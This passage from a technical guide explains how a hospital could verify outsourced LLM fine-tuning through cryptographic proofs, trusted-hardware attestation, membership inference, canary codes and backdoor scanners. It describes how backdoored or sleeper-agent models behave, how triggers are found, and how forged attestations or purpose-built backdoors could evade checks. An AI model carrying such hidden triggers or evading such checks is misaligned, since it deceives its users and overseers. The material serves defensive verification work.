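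Proving only some of the steps would be much cheaper. VeriML, an earlier system for simple models, had the provider commit to its intermediate results and later prove a random sample of steps. If the hospital's provider proved ten random steps, this would take about 43 GPU-hours and cost $86. A provider that stopped at step 600 and invented the rest would have only a 0.6% chance of going undetected, but one that altered a single step would go undetected 99% of the time, as it would with an auditor's spot checks.

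The hospital should repeat the run for $9 if the model is open-weight. For a closed model, proofs of sampled steps may be worth the money if the provider's software supports them. A full proof makes more sense when thousands of customers depend on the same training run, because the provider pays for it once and every customer can check it.

### Proofs of performance

Although its full title promises a proof of training, zkLLMPoT doesn't prove anything about how a model's weights came about. It proves that a committed checkpoint reaches a stated score on inputs that an auditor chose. The order of events matters:

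1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the average loss, and an acceptable range.
2. The provider commits to the weights.
3. The auditor reveals the test inputs.
4. The provider runs the model on them and proves that the committed weights give the claimed score.

The provider has to commit to the weights before seeing the test inputs, so it can't adjust the checkpoint to suit the test. The test takes the same amount of computation whether training took ten steps or a million. The auditor can also choose other measures, such as the difference in loss between two groups of patients or the loss on a single record. An unusually low loss on that record may mean the model memorised it.

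This would help a hospital that wanted a trustworthy score for a closed model. But a provider that stopped training early, or added another client's patient notes, would still pass if the model scored well enough. The provider also sees the test notes, so the hospital shouldn't reuse them to test a later version of the model.

The published times need some care too. Liang and colleagues measured the main operations separately, so a complete proof may take longer.

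### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof, like an exact repeat of the run, doesn't show that the notes are clean or that the hospital had the right to use them.

The proof also can't rule out a backdoor in the base model. If the base model's developer published a commitment to its weights, the hospital can at least check that the provider started from those weights. With a closed model, the developer and the provider are often the same company, in which case a match shows only that the company used the weights it committed to.

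A proof also doesn't show that the proved run was the only one. As with a repeated run, the hospital should choose the random numbers, so that the provider can't try several sets and prove the run whose result it prefers. A proof of the agreed run can't reveal whether the provider also used the notes to train its own model, so the hospital still needs a contract that forbids this.

Ordinary training uses floating-point numbers, while VeriLoRA and similar systems prove a version of training that uses whole numbers. The two versions give slightly different weights, so the hospital should insist on receiving the weights the proof covers and run its medical tests on those. Akgül and colleagues report that their whole-number version raised perplexity by 2–3%, which may not matter for summaries but is worth checking.

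The software can have a bug even if the mathematics is right. Xia and colleagues found one in a modified version of zkLLM, a system for proving that a language model produced a particular output. The code didn't tie the values of the weights to the claim, so a proof still passed after someone changed the weights. A hospital should ask whether independent experts have reviewed the prover, and should test whether verification fails with altered weights and data.

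### Proving that every record is authorised

A provider can also prove that it used only records from an authorised set, without showing which ones. This could help the public data trust that Chan and colleagues proposed, which would need to check that developers had used no other data. The trust would publish the Merkle root of its approved records, and the developer would prove that the hash of each hidden training record belongs to the tree with that root.

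The lookup method can do the same job, with the authorised records as the table and the training records as the values used. If the hospital's 128,000 notes form the table and the provider proves that the count for each note is 1, then the provider used every note once and nothing else. This single check would detect added, missing and repeated notes.

Verifiable Fine-Tuning extends this idea to licences and quotas. Its commitments tie each data source to a manifest that records its licence, its processing and how much the run may draw from it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a more flexible design called ZkAudit.

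That 2026 survey explains that the provider first commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can later ask questions, such as whether every record came from an approved list, and the provider proves its answers.

A proof that a dataset is authorised must refer to the same data commitment as the proof of training. Otherwise, the provider could prove that one dataset was authorised and train on another. The training data must also match the authorised data exactly, so a provider that cleans the text first must either prove the cleaning step or ask the authority to approve the cleaned version.

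### A proposal for the largest models

Proving every step of a large base-training run is far too expensive. Even for a base model with 8 billion weights, if proving multiplied the computation by 1,000, 500,000 GPU-hours would become 500 million and cost $1 billion. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to limit the extra cost of training to 2–10%.

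Their design records the entire run but proves only the steps that an auditor challenges. Before training, the developer commits to the model's structure, the data and the starting weights. During training, its GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. A device belonging to the auditor also records the traffic between machines, which makes it much harder for the developer to fake a run. After signing the record, the auditor picks steps at random. The developer repeats those steps from saved weights and proves that the results match the hashes. Unlike VeriLoRA, the design would prove the floating-point calculations that the GPUs actually performed.

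Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the costs for a model with 405 billion weights and a training budget of $100 million:

| Extra work during training | Share of training cost |
|---|---|
| Making the calculations exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% |
| Storing the weights from the last 100 steps (81 terabytes) | Under 0.1% |

The total of $2 million to $10 million excludes the cost of producing the proofs and is an estimate for a system that nobody has built. The figure for repeatable calculations comes from a model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs. One common way of dividing a larger model among GPUs currently loses 64–89% of its communication speed when the results have to be repeatable, and the software proposed to fix this doesn't exist yet.

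The design covers only base training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights at a time. Like other spot checks, random challenges would probably miss a change to a single step.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and expect a working proof of concept to take about 36 months, which would be mid-2029. Xia and colleagues cite the paper under a more cautious title that mentions only "proposals and challenges". If the system works, the hospital could start from a base model whose developer had committed to its training data and faced random checks throughout the run. Until then, the hospital would have to trust the base model's weights, even with a perfect proof of its own fine-tuning.

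## Attesting a training run with secure hardware

A provider that keeps its base model secret can run the hospital's job inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor. The hardware signs a statement of what ran, and the hospital can check it without seeing the base weights. Using a TEE usually added 10–13% to training time in a recent benchmark, whereas a cryptographic proof multiplies the computation by about a thousand. But the hospital has to trust the chip makers, and security also depends on who can open the server.

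### Checking the software before releasing the notes

The hardware encrypts a TEE's memory with keys that the rest of the machine cannot access. Intel's older SGX technology protects a single program this way. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, the kind of simulated computer that cloud firms rent out, so ordinary training software can run inside it. Engineers call the protected machine a confidential virtual machine.

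Isolation doesn't help if the provider puts the wrong software inside. Remote attestation lets the hospital check the software before the provider can read a single note:

1. The hospital encrypts its notes and sends them to the provider, but keeps the key.
2. The provider starts a confidential virtual machine with the agreed software. The hardware computes a hash of that software at launch, which engineers call a measurement.
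3. The hospital sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The software creates a public and a private key. The processor then signs a report containing the measurement, the nonce and the public key.
5. The hospital checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, the nonce against the one it sent, and the measurement against the value it expects.
6. If everything matches, the hospital encrypts the data key with the public key from the report. Only the software inside that virtual machine can decrypt it.

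The nonce prevents the provider from replaying an old report, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains for a similar design. To get the expected measurement, the hospital's auditor should read the source code, build the software and compute the hash independently. If the hospital copies the hash from the provider's website instead, a match shows only that the provider ran the software it published.

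The provider may also be able to read the data after launch. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) warn in *ENCLAVEX* that an administrator who uses Kubernetes, a common tool for managing cloud software, can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read its data. In the hospital's case, that administrator probably works for the provider. The researchers' system releases keys only to the measured application, not to the whole virtual machine, and disables the functions that copy memory to a file. A simpler precaution is to agree on software that doesn't accept remote logins.

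### From the processor to the GPU

The processor's report doesn't cover the GPU, where most of the training happens. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs therefore have a confidential mode and produce their own attestation reports.

Schambach and colleagues describe the procedure for Hopper. Software in the virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce and gets back a signed report. The GPU generated the signing key when it started, and a permanent identity key inside the chip signed that key. The software traces these signatures back to NVIDIA's certificates and checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them. It then downloads NVIDIA's reference values for the driver and firmware in use and compares them with the report.

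The hospital can rely on this check because the software that performs it is part of the virtual machine the hospital has already measured. If the provider attached an ordinary GPU instead, there would be no valid GPU report.

The connections need protection too, so the hardware on Blackwell machines encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPU and between GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that the GPU releases the keys for its confidential session only after attestation succeeds.

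### Adding the data and the weights

So far, the hospital knows which software started on which hardware, but not which notes the software read or which weights it produced. To attest the training itself, the software has to put all four into one signed statement.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, show how to do this for language models. For a fine-tuning job, their software hashes the base weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the settings, the dataset and the finished model. It passes these hashes to the processor with the name of the operation and the nonce, and the processor signs them together with the software's measurement:

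statement = signature(measurement, operation, nonce, input hashes, output hashes).

A provider can sign the same list without secure hardware, but the hospital would have to trust the provider that the list is accurate. With the hardware, the measurement identifies the program that produced the hashes, and the auditor has read that program. If the program issues a statement only after completing all 1,000 steps, a provider that stops at step 600 won't get one.

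The program must hash the notes as it loads them into protected memory. If it hashed a file on disk and read it again later, the provider could swap the file in between. The hospital's notes take up only half a gigabyte, so the program can load all of them at the start, compute Merkle root B from that copy and train on the same copy.

Larger datasets have to stay on disk, and training software usually reads them in random order. PAL\*M handles this with a multiset hash, which gives the same result in any order. It turns each record, joined to its position number, into a large number. It then multiplies these numbers together and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime. Suppose that the prime is 101 and three records give 12, 7 and 30. Then

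12 × 7 × 30 = 2,520, which leaves a remainder of 96.

Reading the records in another order still gives 96. Skipping the third record gives 84, and reading the second twice instead of the third gives 83. The real system uses a prime with 2,048 binary digits, so that nobody can feasibly find a different dataset with the same result. The method works only if the program reads every record exactly once, as the hospital's job does.

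Statements can also form a chain. If the provider filters the notes before training, one statement can record the hashes before and after filtering, and the next can show that training used the filtered version. The software that dropped the longest 2% of notes would then produce a hash that doesn't match root B, and the auditor could find the length limit in the measured code.

### Laminator, Atlas, PAL\*M and EVOLVE

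PAL\*M builds on *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), which attested the training of classifiers on Intel SGX. Laminator can also attest a model's test score, statistics about its training data, or the fact that a particular model gave a particular answer. It relies on outside certifiers for facts that no computation can establish, such as where a dataset came from. Laminator has to run all its computation inside one protected program on the processor, which would be far too slow for the hospital's model.

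*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) covers more of a model's history. Each stage from data preparation to deployment produces an attested record, and a separate service keeps the records so that others can check them. The paper specifically considers training providers that skip steps to save money. However, Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that Atlas leaves the GPU outside the protected system, and that its hashes of whole files don't rule out the data being swapped while the training run is reading it.

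| System | What it attests | Hardware | Tests and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laminator (2024) | That stated data and settings produced a model; also scores, data statistics and single answers | Intel SGX, no GPU | Classifiers; negligible beyond the TEE's own cost, according to Duddu and colleagues |
| Atlas (2025) | Each stage of a model's history | Processor TEE, with the GPU unprotected | Fine-tuning of two small language models; cites under 10% for an earlier system that fine-tuned Llama 2 in Intel TEEs |
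| PAL\*M (January 2026) | That stated data, settings and base weights produced a model; also data preparation, tests and answers | Intel TDX and one NVIDIA H100 | LoRA fine-tuning of an 8-billion-weight model; 0.19% or 1.4% beyond the TEE's own cost |
| EVOLVE (November 2026) | That a requested operation ran and that nothing else wrote its output | Intel TDX, no GPU | Small classifiers answering requests; 1.07 or 2.13 times the usual time |

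PAL\*M is the closest match to the hospital's order. Its designers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with a LoRA adapter on about 52,000 examples. With the data in memory, the job took 268.8 minutes instead of 268.3, an increase of 0.19%. With the data on disk, the increase was 1.4%, because the multiset hash takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record. For the hospital's 128,000 notes, this would be

128,000 × 0.0024 seconds ≈ 5 minutes,

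or about 2% of a 4.3-hour run. Light work suffers much more from this fixed cost. When the data stayed on disk, attesting its preparation added about 60%. The abstract's claim of under 11% for common operations is also slightly generous, since one of the attested model tests took about 13% longer.

The measurement in these systems describes the software only at launch, so an attacker who later exploits a bug in a library such as PyTorch could change the weights or the program's behaviour without changing the measurement. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, designed EVOLVE to close this gap. It sends most of the program's memory writes, and any function call whose target isn't fixed in advance, through a small monitor. The monitor records whether the requested operation started and finished, and whether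 any unauthorised write or call occurred. The evidence is valid only if all these checks pass.

EVOLVE added 7% to the time per request for decision trees, while simple neural networks took 2.13 times as long on average. It can't yet protect the hospital's run, because it doesn't track what the GPU writes to memory, and its tests covered answering requests, not training. For now, the hospital should insist on up-to-date libraries and as little other software in the virtual machine as possible.

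### The cost of confidential training

PAL\*M's percentages don't include the overhead of the TEE itself, because its designers compared jobs already running in one. Asad and Grunseid measured that overhead on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs by running the same jobs with and without the protections.

| Training job on eight GPUs | Ordinary step | Confidential step | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
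| Dense model, 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| Mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion weights | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |
| Dense model, 41 billion weights, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |

The arithmetic inside each GPU ran at almost full speed. The extra time came from encrypting the traffic between GPUs, which must exchange results at every step. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) examines this overhead in a common setup where each GPU trains on different examples and the GPUs then combine their gradients. The gradient exchanges are larger and more frequent than the transfers that bring in the training data. The paper suggests reducing the overhead by changing how much data the GPUs send in each exchange.

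Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which probably benefits from low figures, but they publish enough detail for others to repeat their tests. They did not measure how long attestation or starting the virtual machine took.

The hospital's job could run on a single GPU, so there would be no traffic between GPUs to encrypt. Even if the TEE added 13% and hashing added 2%, the computing would cost between $10 and $11 instead of $9, although a cloud firm may charge more for confidential machines.

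The 13% isn't a reliable estimate for a large base model, which needs many servers. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode blocks the usual direct route between a GPU's memory and the network, so data has to pass through the processors at both ends. They didn't measure how much this slows training. PAL\*M also leaves proofs of training across several machines to future work.

A provider with older GPUs could use a mixed design. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a protected processor holds the model, the random numbers and the checking code, while an ordinary GPU calculates the gradients. The processor recalculates a random part of the GPU's work, which would probably expose a GPU that returned many false results but could miss a single false result. Keeping the random numbers in the protected processor also makes it harder for a provider to plant a backdoor by choosing them.

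### The cost of confidential inference

The figures for running a finished model vary much more, mainly because of software. On one B200, Asad and Grunseid found that an 8-billion-weight model lost 34–39% of its throughput with a standard version of SGLang, a program for serving language models. After they modified the software, a 72-billion-weight model lost under 1% in most tests. Schambach and colleagues measured losses of 35–63% for an 8-billion-weight model on an H200. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports a loss of under 7% for a model of that size.

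One cause is that each command from the processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. This delay doesn't depend on the size of the calculation, so it matters less when the GPU answers many requests together. Another cause is that standard software has to wait for each new token to return from the GPU, when it would normally prepare the next step in the meantime.

Encrypting traffic also slows models spread over several GPUs. A large model on eight B200s slowed by about 3% when it wrote 2,048 tokens in response to 1,024, but by 14.4% when it wrote only 256. Summaries of clinical notes are short answers to long inputs, so a hospital that uses a large model should have the host measure the slowdown on the hospital's own notes.

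### When the provider holds the machines

In October 2025, the TEE.fail project reported that researchers with physical access to servers had extracted attestation keys and passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation without the protections it is meant to verify.

This matters more to the hospital than to most cloud customers. A TEE usually protects a customer from intruders and curious administrators, who rarely get near the hardware. Here the hospital is checking the provider, which may own the building that houses the hardware. A provider with an extracted key could train on something else, then sign a statement listing the right notes, code and weights, and the signature would be valid. The hospital might also send its data key to a machine without the TEE's protections.

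A provider might go to this trouble to plant a backdoor in a widely used model or to read valuable data, but it wouldn't do so to save $3.40 by stopping one small job early. It could use one extracted key to deceive many customers.

The chip makers say that their products are not meant to stop physical attacks and that operators should control access to their servers. Most of the researchers also exclude physical attacks, as Atlas, PAL\*M and EVOLVE do. Schambach and colleagues include memory probing among the attacks their design should withstand, which now looks too optimistic. Relying on the operator to control access is reasonable for a bank that trusts its cloud firm's guards, but it doesn't protect a customer who distrusts the operator.

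Better site controls help only if someone other than the provider enforces them. Locks, cameras and tamper-evident seals make it harder to interfere with a server unnoticed, but the provider's staff may hold the keys and the recordings. An independent auditor would have to inspect the site at short notice, and such inspections would be far too expensive for one hospital's training job.

Another defence is to bind each chip to a location. A trusted party records the identities of the chips in a secure data centre, and customers reject statements from any other chip. A key taken from a server elsewhere would then be useless. However, the list can't reveal tampering inside an approved data centre, and someone has to update it whenever the operator replaces a machine.

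For the hospital, the most practical answer is a third-party host. The provider supplies the software and the encrypted base weights, while a separate cloud firm controls the building. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes products such as Azure Confidential VMs as essentially collaborations between hardware vendors and cloud operators. The provider and the hospital can each check the attestation before releasing the keys to the weights and the notes, so neither has to show its secrets to the other. The provider would need help from the cloud firm or one of its employees to forge an attestation by physical means. The hospital should therefore ask whether the cloud firm has invested in the provider.

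If the base model is open-weight, repeating the run for $9 is still the better check, because it doesn't depend on any chip's secret key. An attested run on a third-party cloud makes most sense when the provider won't show its base weights to an auditor.

### What the hospital should ask for

Before signing, the hospital should ask for the training software's source code, instructions for building it, and the name of the company that controls the servers. The provider should also agree to start the run only after the hospital has checked the attestation and released the data key. At the end, the hospital should receive one signed statement with these parts:

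| Part of the statement | What the hospital compares it with | What a mismatch suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | The number it sent for this run | An old statement |
| Software measurement | The hash its auditor computed | Altered or updated software |
| GPU report | NVIDIA's current reference values | Outdated or altered firmware; a missing report suggests an unprotected GPU |
| Base model hash | Hash A in the contract | A different base model |
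| Dataset hash | Merkle root B | Added, missing or changed notes |
| Settings hash | The agreed settings, including the hospital's random seed | For example, fewer training steps |
| Output hash | The hash of the delivered file | A different or altered model |

A measurement can fail to match for a harmless reason. If the provider fixes a security bug on Monday and the hospital's list still contains Friday's value, the check fails. The hospital should withhold the data key while its auditor reads the change, rebuilds the software and computes the new value.

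It should then delete the old value from its list. Otherwise the provider could start Friday's buggy version again and pass every check. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* notes that the strength of the evidence depends partly on how fresh the reference values are. The same applies to GPU firmware, since a report with a valid signature can still describe a version with a known flaw.

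The hospital should save the statement with the certificates, the reference values and the results of the revocation check. An auditor reading the statement a year later can use the nonce to judge when the run took place only if the hospital recorded when it sent the nonce. For statements that other people will check later, Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend deriving the nonce from a timestamp.

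The last row of the table applies only if the hospital receives the weights. If the provider keeps them, the hospital has no file to hash and needs separate evidence that the hosted model is the one the run produced.

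## Testing a finished model for undeclared data and hidden behaviour

Repeating, proving or attesting a training run requires the provider's help. A customer with only the finished model can still send it text and study the answers, and can also examine the weights if the provider supplied them. These tests can give strong evidence that a provider used particular data, but mainly when the customer prepared for them before handing the data over. They can also find some backdoors, most reliably those that always produce the same output.

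### Testing for a single item

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given item was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues introduced it in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) and tried it on classifiers trained by Google's and Amazon's commercial services. One of their datasets contained hospital discharge records, and just learning that a patient is in such data can breach their privacy.

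As in the memorisation check for checkpoints, a low loss on a note suggests that the model trained on it. In the simplest version, the tester flags any note whose loss is below a threshold. But a routine discharge letter full of standard phrases will have a low loss even if it was not in the training data.

Stronger tests correct for this with reference models, which the tester trains with and without the note. Suppose that the loss on the note averages 1.8 in reference models that trained on it and 2.0 in those that did not, and that both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the suspect model's loss is 1.85, that result is

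e^(−0.125) ÷ e^(−1.125) = e ≈ 2.7

times as likely if the model trained on the note as if it didn't.

To test whether a model was trained on a particular note, the tester needs a copy of the note and the probability the model gives each token in it. Some hosted services don't provide these probabilities. The hospital has its own notes, so it can test whether the provider's other models were trained on them. It can't test whether its own model was trained on another client's notes unless that client helps.

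### Why early results looked better than they were

Researchers usually evaluate these tests by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the test rates a random training item as more suspicious than a random item from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

Several studies of membership inference on language models reported AUCs of around 0.8. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) explains that these studies compared text from before a model's training cutoff with text from after it. A model whose data ends in 2017 will predict an article about a 2023 referendum poorly, whether or not it trained on the older articles in the comparison. When researchers drew both groups from the same source, the tests often did barely better than guessing.

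The hospital could make the same mistake. If its departments adopted a new letter template in January, comparing last year's notes with this year's would mostly measure how familiar the model is with the old template.

Hayes and colleagues removed this problem by training more than 4,000 models on random halves of the same pools of web text. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion weights, and each test used 128 reference models. When the models made a single pass over the data, which is common in large training runs, the best AUC was 0.699. This means the test scored an outside item as more likely to be training data than it scored a real training item about 30% of the time. For the model with about 1 billion weights, the AUC was only 0.553.

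The test works better when the model has trained on the same data more than once. On a model with 44 million weights, the test had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over the training data, and 0.744 after two passes over half as much data. The hospital's contract calls for a single pass, so a test on any one of its notes would probably be weak.

Membership inference tests also frequently flag items that merely resemble a training item, as Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. They describe an auditor who presents such a test in court, and a defendant who discredits it by showing how often it wrongly flags similar items. Tests on clinical notes would be easy to discredit this way because many notes are near-copies of each other.

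### Pooling the evidence from many items

*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models trained with fewer passes over more data show less sign of having memorised any one item. Recent tests therefore combine weak signals from many items, an approach called dataset inference.

Suppose that training lowers the loss on a note by 0.02 on average, while losses vary between notes with a standard deviation of 0.3. The effect is invisible in one note. But if the hospital compares 5,000 notes it sent to the provider with 5,000 it kept back, the standard error of the difference is

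0.3 × √(2/5,000) = 0.006.

A difference of 0.02 is more than three times as large. If the two groups were alike to begin with, chance alone would produce a difference that big in the suspicious direction less than once in 2,000 tests.

Published writers rarely have two similar groups of texts to compare. One proposal is to compare an article with its unpublished drafts, but the final version is usually more polished, which may lower the model's loss on it.

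### Why a positive result may not prove anything

To use a test as evidence, the customer has to know its false-positive rate, which is how often it flags data that the developer did not use. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that nobody can measure this rate for a large commercial model. Measuring it would require training the same model many times without the disputed item, but outsiders don't know the rest of the data or the training procedure, and they could not afford the training.

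Testing the model on other items that it was certainly not trained on doesn't reliably show how often the test would wrongly flag the disputed item. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a model that never trained on the disputed item has a loss of either 0 or 1 on it, with equal probability, and a loss of 1 on every other unseen item. A tester who flags any loss below 0.5 would find no false positives among the other items, but would wrongly accuse the developer half the time.

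Comparing versions of a published work can also wrongly suggest that a developer trained on it, because other texts repeat its details. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on her books would still predict the Harry Potter version far better than the Leo Osborne version, because it would have trained on reviews, fan fiction and encyclopaedia articles about Harry Potter.

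The argument is convincing for a large closed model but weaker for a small fine-tuning job. If the hospital had the base weights and the provider's settings, it could train 128 reference models for about $1,100, but it would learn more by repeating the provider's run for $9.

The hospital also has an advantage over a novelist, because nobody outside the hospital has written about its notes. Before the handover, it has to choose at random which 5,000 notes to keep back. If it doesn't later send those notes to the provider as test prompts, any model that trained on neither the withheld notes nor the ones handed over should perform similarly on both groups. The pooled comparison then has a known false-positive rate.

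### Marking records before release

A customer can also add something to the data that makes later use easier to prove. Zhang and colleagues suggest a random mark, or canary, such as a nine-digit identifier in each article a news site publishes. The hospital could do this as follows:

1. Its auditor writes a list of 1,000 equally plausible document reference codes.
2. The auditor picks one at random, and the hospital adds it to the footer of some notes before computing Merkle root B.
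3. The auditor keeps the list and the choice secret, but gives the provider a commitment to both.
4. Later, the auditor calculates a suspect model's loss on all 1,000 codes and ranks them from lowest to highest.

If the model never trained on the marked notes, the planted code is no more likely than any other to come first. The chance that it does so is therefore 1 in 1,000. In general,

false-positive rate ≤ *k* ÷ number of possible marks,

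where the auditor reports use only if the planted mark ranks among the first *k*. A place in the top ten would still have at most a 1% chance of arising without use. The auditor needs to know nothing about how the developer trained the model.

The auditor should choose the code because a dishonest hospital could pick one the model already ranked highly. The code must also be meaningless, so that nobody quotes it elsewhere. If the auditor tests 20 models, the chance that the planted code comes first by luck in at least one rises to about 2%, so the auditor should report every test.

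A customer can learn more by using several marks. Suppose the hospital puts one code in the longest 2% of its notes and another in an equal number of ordinary notes. If the code from the ordinary notes ranks first in the delivered model and the code from the long notes ranks 412th, the provider's software may have dropped the long notes. Giving each provider a different code would also help the hospital work out whose copy of the notes reached a third company.

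A code that ranks poorly is much weaker evidence, since the model may have trained on the notes without memorising the code. Repeating the code in more notes should make memorisation more likely, but it also makes the code easier for a provider to find and delete. The delivered model might also print the code in its summaries, so the hospital should try the method on a small run first.

Watermarking spreads the mark through the wording of the text. The data owner uses a secret key to favour some words slightly over others, and a model that trains on the text picks up the same preference. Zhang and colleagues report that this preference is detectable even when only 5% of the training text is watermarked. Watermarking could suit model-written examples, but a hospital shouldn't reword clinical notes to watermark them.

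### Extracted text and output tracing

Sometimes a model reproduces its training data. If a short prompt leads it to write several distinctive sentences that match a private document, coincidence is very unlikely. Zhang and colleagues consider this sound evidence that the document was used in training, if the passage is long, unpredictable and absent from the prompt. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract an item and how well membership inference worked on it, so it makes sense to try both extraction and membership inference.

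Extraction is one of the few ways to discover data the hospital didn't know to look for. If its model writes a detailed note about a patient the hospital never treated, the hospital should ask the provider for an explanation. The model may have invented the patient, so only a match with a real record would confirm that the note came from undeclared data.

When a developer has published all its training data, customers can search it for the source of an answer. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMoTrace does this for OLMo models by highlighting long passages in an answer that appear word for word in the training data. If the hospital's model were based on OLMo and recommended an abandoned dose, the hospital could look for the advice in OLMo's training data and in its own notes. A match shows only that the words were in the data, and other documents may have influenced the answer more. If the model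 paraphrased the advice, the search might find no match.

### What the TrojAI programme found

Tests for undeclared data would miss a backdoor that came from the agreed data or the base model. The largest public effort to find backdoors in finished models was TrojAI. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started it in 2020. Research teams built detectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran a public leaderboard. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* identifies two main methods.

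Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has similar models for comparison. In large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out.

Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave across many examples. It takes far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew. A tester can confirm the result by adding the suspected trigger to new inputs.

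The teams found that models also develop "natural trojans" without an attacker. An image model may learn to associate cows with grass because its training pictures usually show them together. The hospital's model could learn to associate one clinic's letterhead with a diagnosis. A scanner might flag that shortcut, and the hospital would want to fix it, but the shortcut would not be evidence of sabotage.

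Methods that worked on images often needed substantial changes before they worked on text. In large language models, a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. The final report describes traditional detection methods as obsolete for these models because there are too many possible inputs to search.

### Scanners for language models

One team in the competition nevertheless got a perfect AUC of 1.00 in a round on language models. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) makes the problem smaller by searching for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 3 × 10³¹ possible seven-token outputs, far too many to try, but BAIT only has to try each token as the first token of an answer.

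BAIT adds a possible first word of a hidden response to about 20 ordinary prompts and checks which words the model is likely to produce next. After the word "Click", a clean model continues differently for a question about national parks than for one about cooking. A model with a backdoor that sends people to a malicious website may continue with that site's address whatever the question. BAIT follows the most likely continuations and flags the model if one sequence remains very likely across the prompts.

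BAIT's average AUC was 0.98 on 153 models with six kinds of attack, compared with 0.61 for five earlier methods. BAIT needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights. Shen and colleagues mainly studied backdoors with one fixed output, while the TrojAI report also covers subtler attacks. That probably explains why BAIT did so well even though the TrojAI report's conclusions were pessimistic.

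Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, developed a scanner at Microsoft that makes the model leak its own poisoned data. They found that backdoored models often memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings.
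2. It finds strings of text that recur in those outputs.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary prompts and measures whether the model processes the string separately from the prompt, becomes unusually certain of its answer and changes what it writes.
4. It ranks the candidates by how strongly they show these signs.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time.

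AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026) reports that Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with fixed outputs and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That sample is so small that a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still raise no false alarms about 5% of the time.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the company's backdoor scanner needs the model's files, so it can't test a model available only through an API. The scanner works less well on backdoors that produce open-ended outputs, such as insecure code that differs each time, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

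A later experiment illustrates one of these limits. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. The researchers let the model generate text freely 512 times, and only one of the results was related to the backdoor. They didn't reproduce Microsoft's whole procedure, but a scanner that depends on leaked examples would have had very little material to analyse.

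Weight analysis has also improved for fine-tuned models. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares a suspect model's weight changes with those of clean models. It detected every backdoor in the study but also flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the method still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test. A customer that doesn't know its provider's learning rate should therefore insist on the adjusted version.

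| Scanner | What the tester needs | Backdoors tested | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | Output probabilities | Six attack types, mainly with fixed outputs | Average AUC of 0.98 | Reflected in the AUC |
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | Fixed outputs | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, adjusted version | Weights, and clean fine-tuned models for comparison | Four designs | 50 of 50 | 0 of 6 |

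The rates come from different models and attacks, so they don't show which scanner is best. Researchers planted all the backdoors themselves, and a real attacker could design one to evade a published scanner. Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem also rules out a scanner that catches every backdoor.

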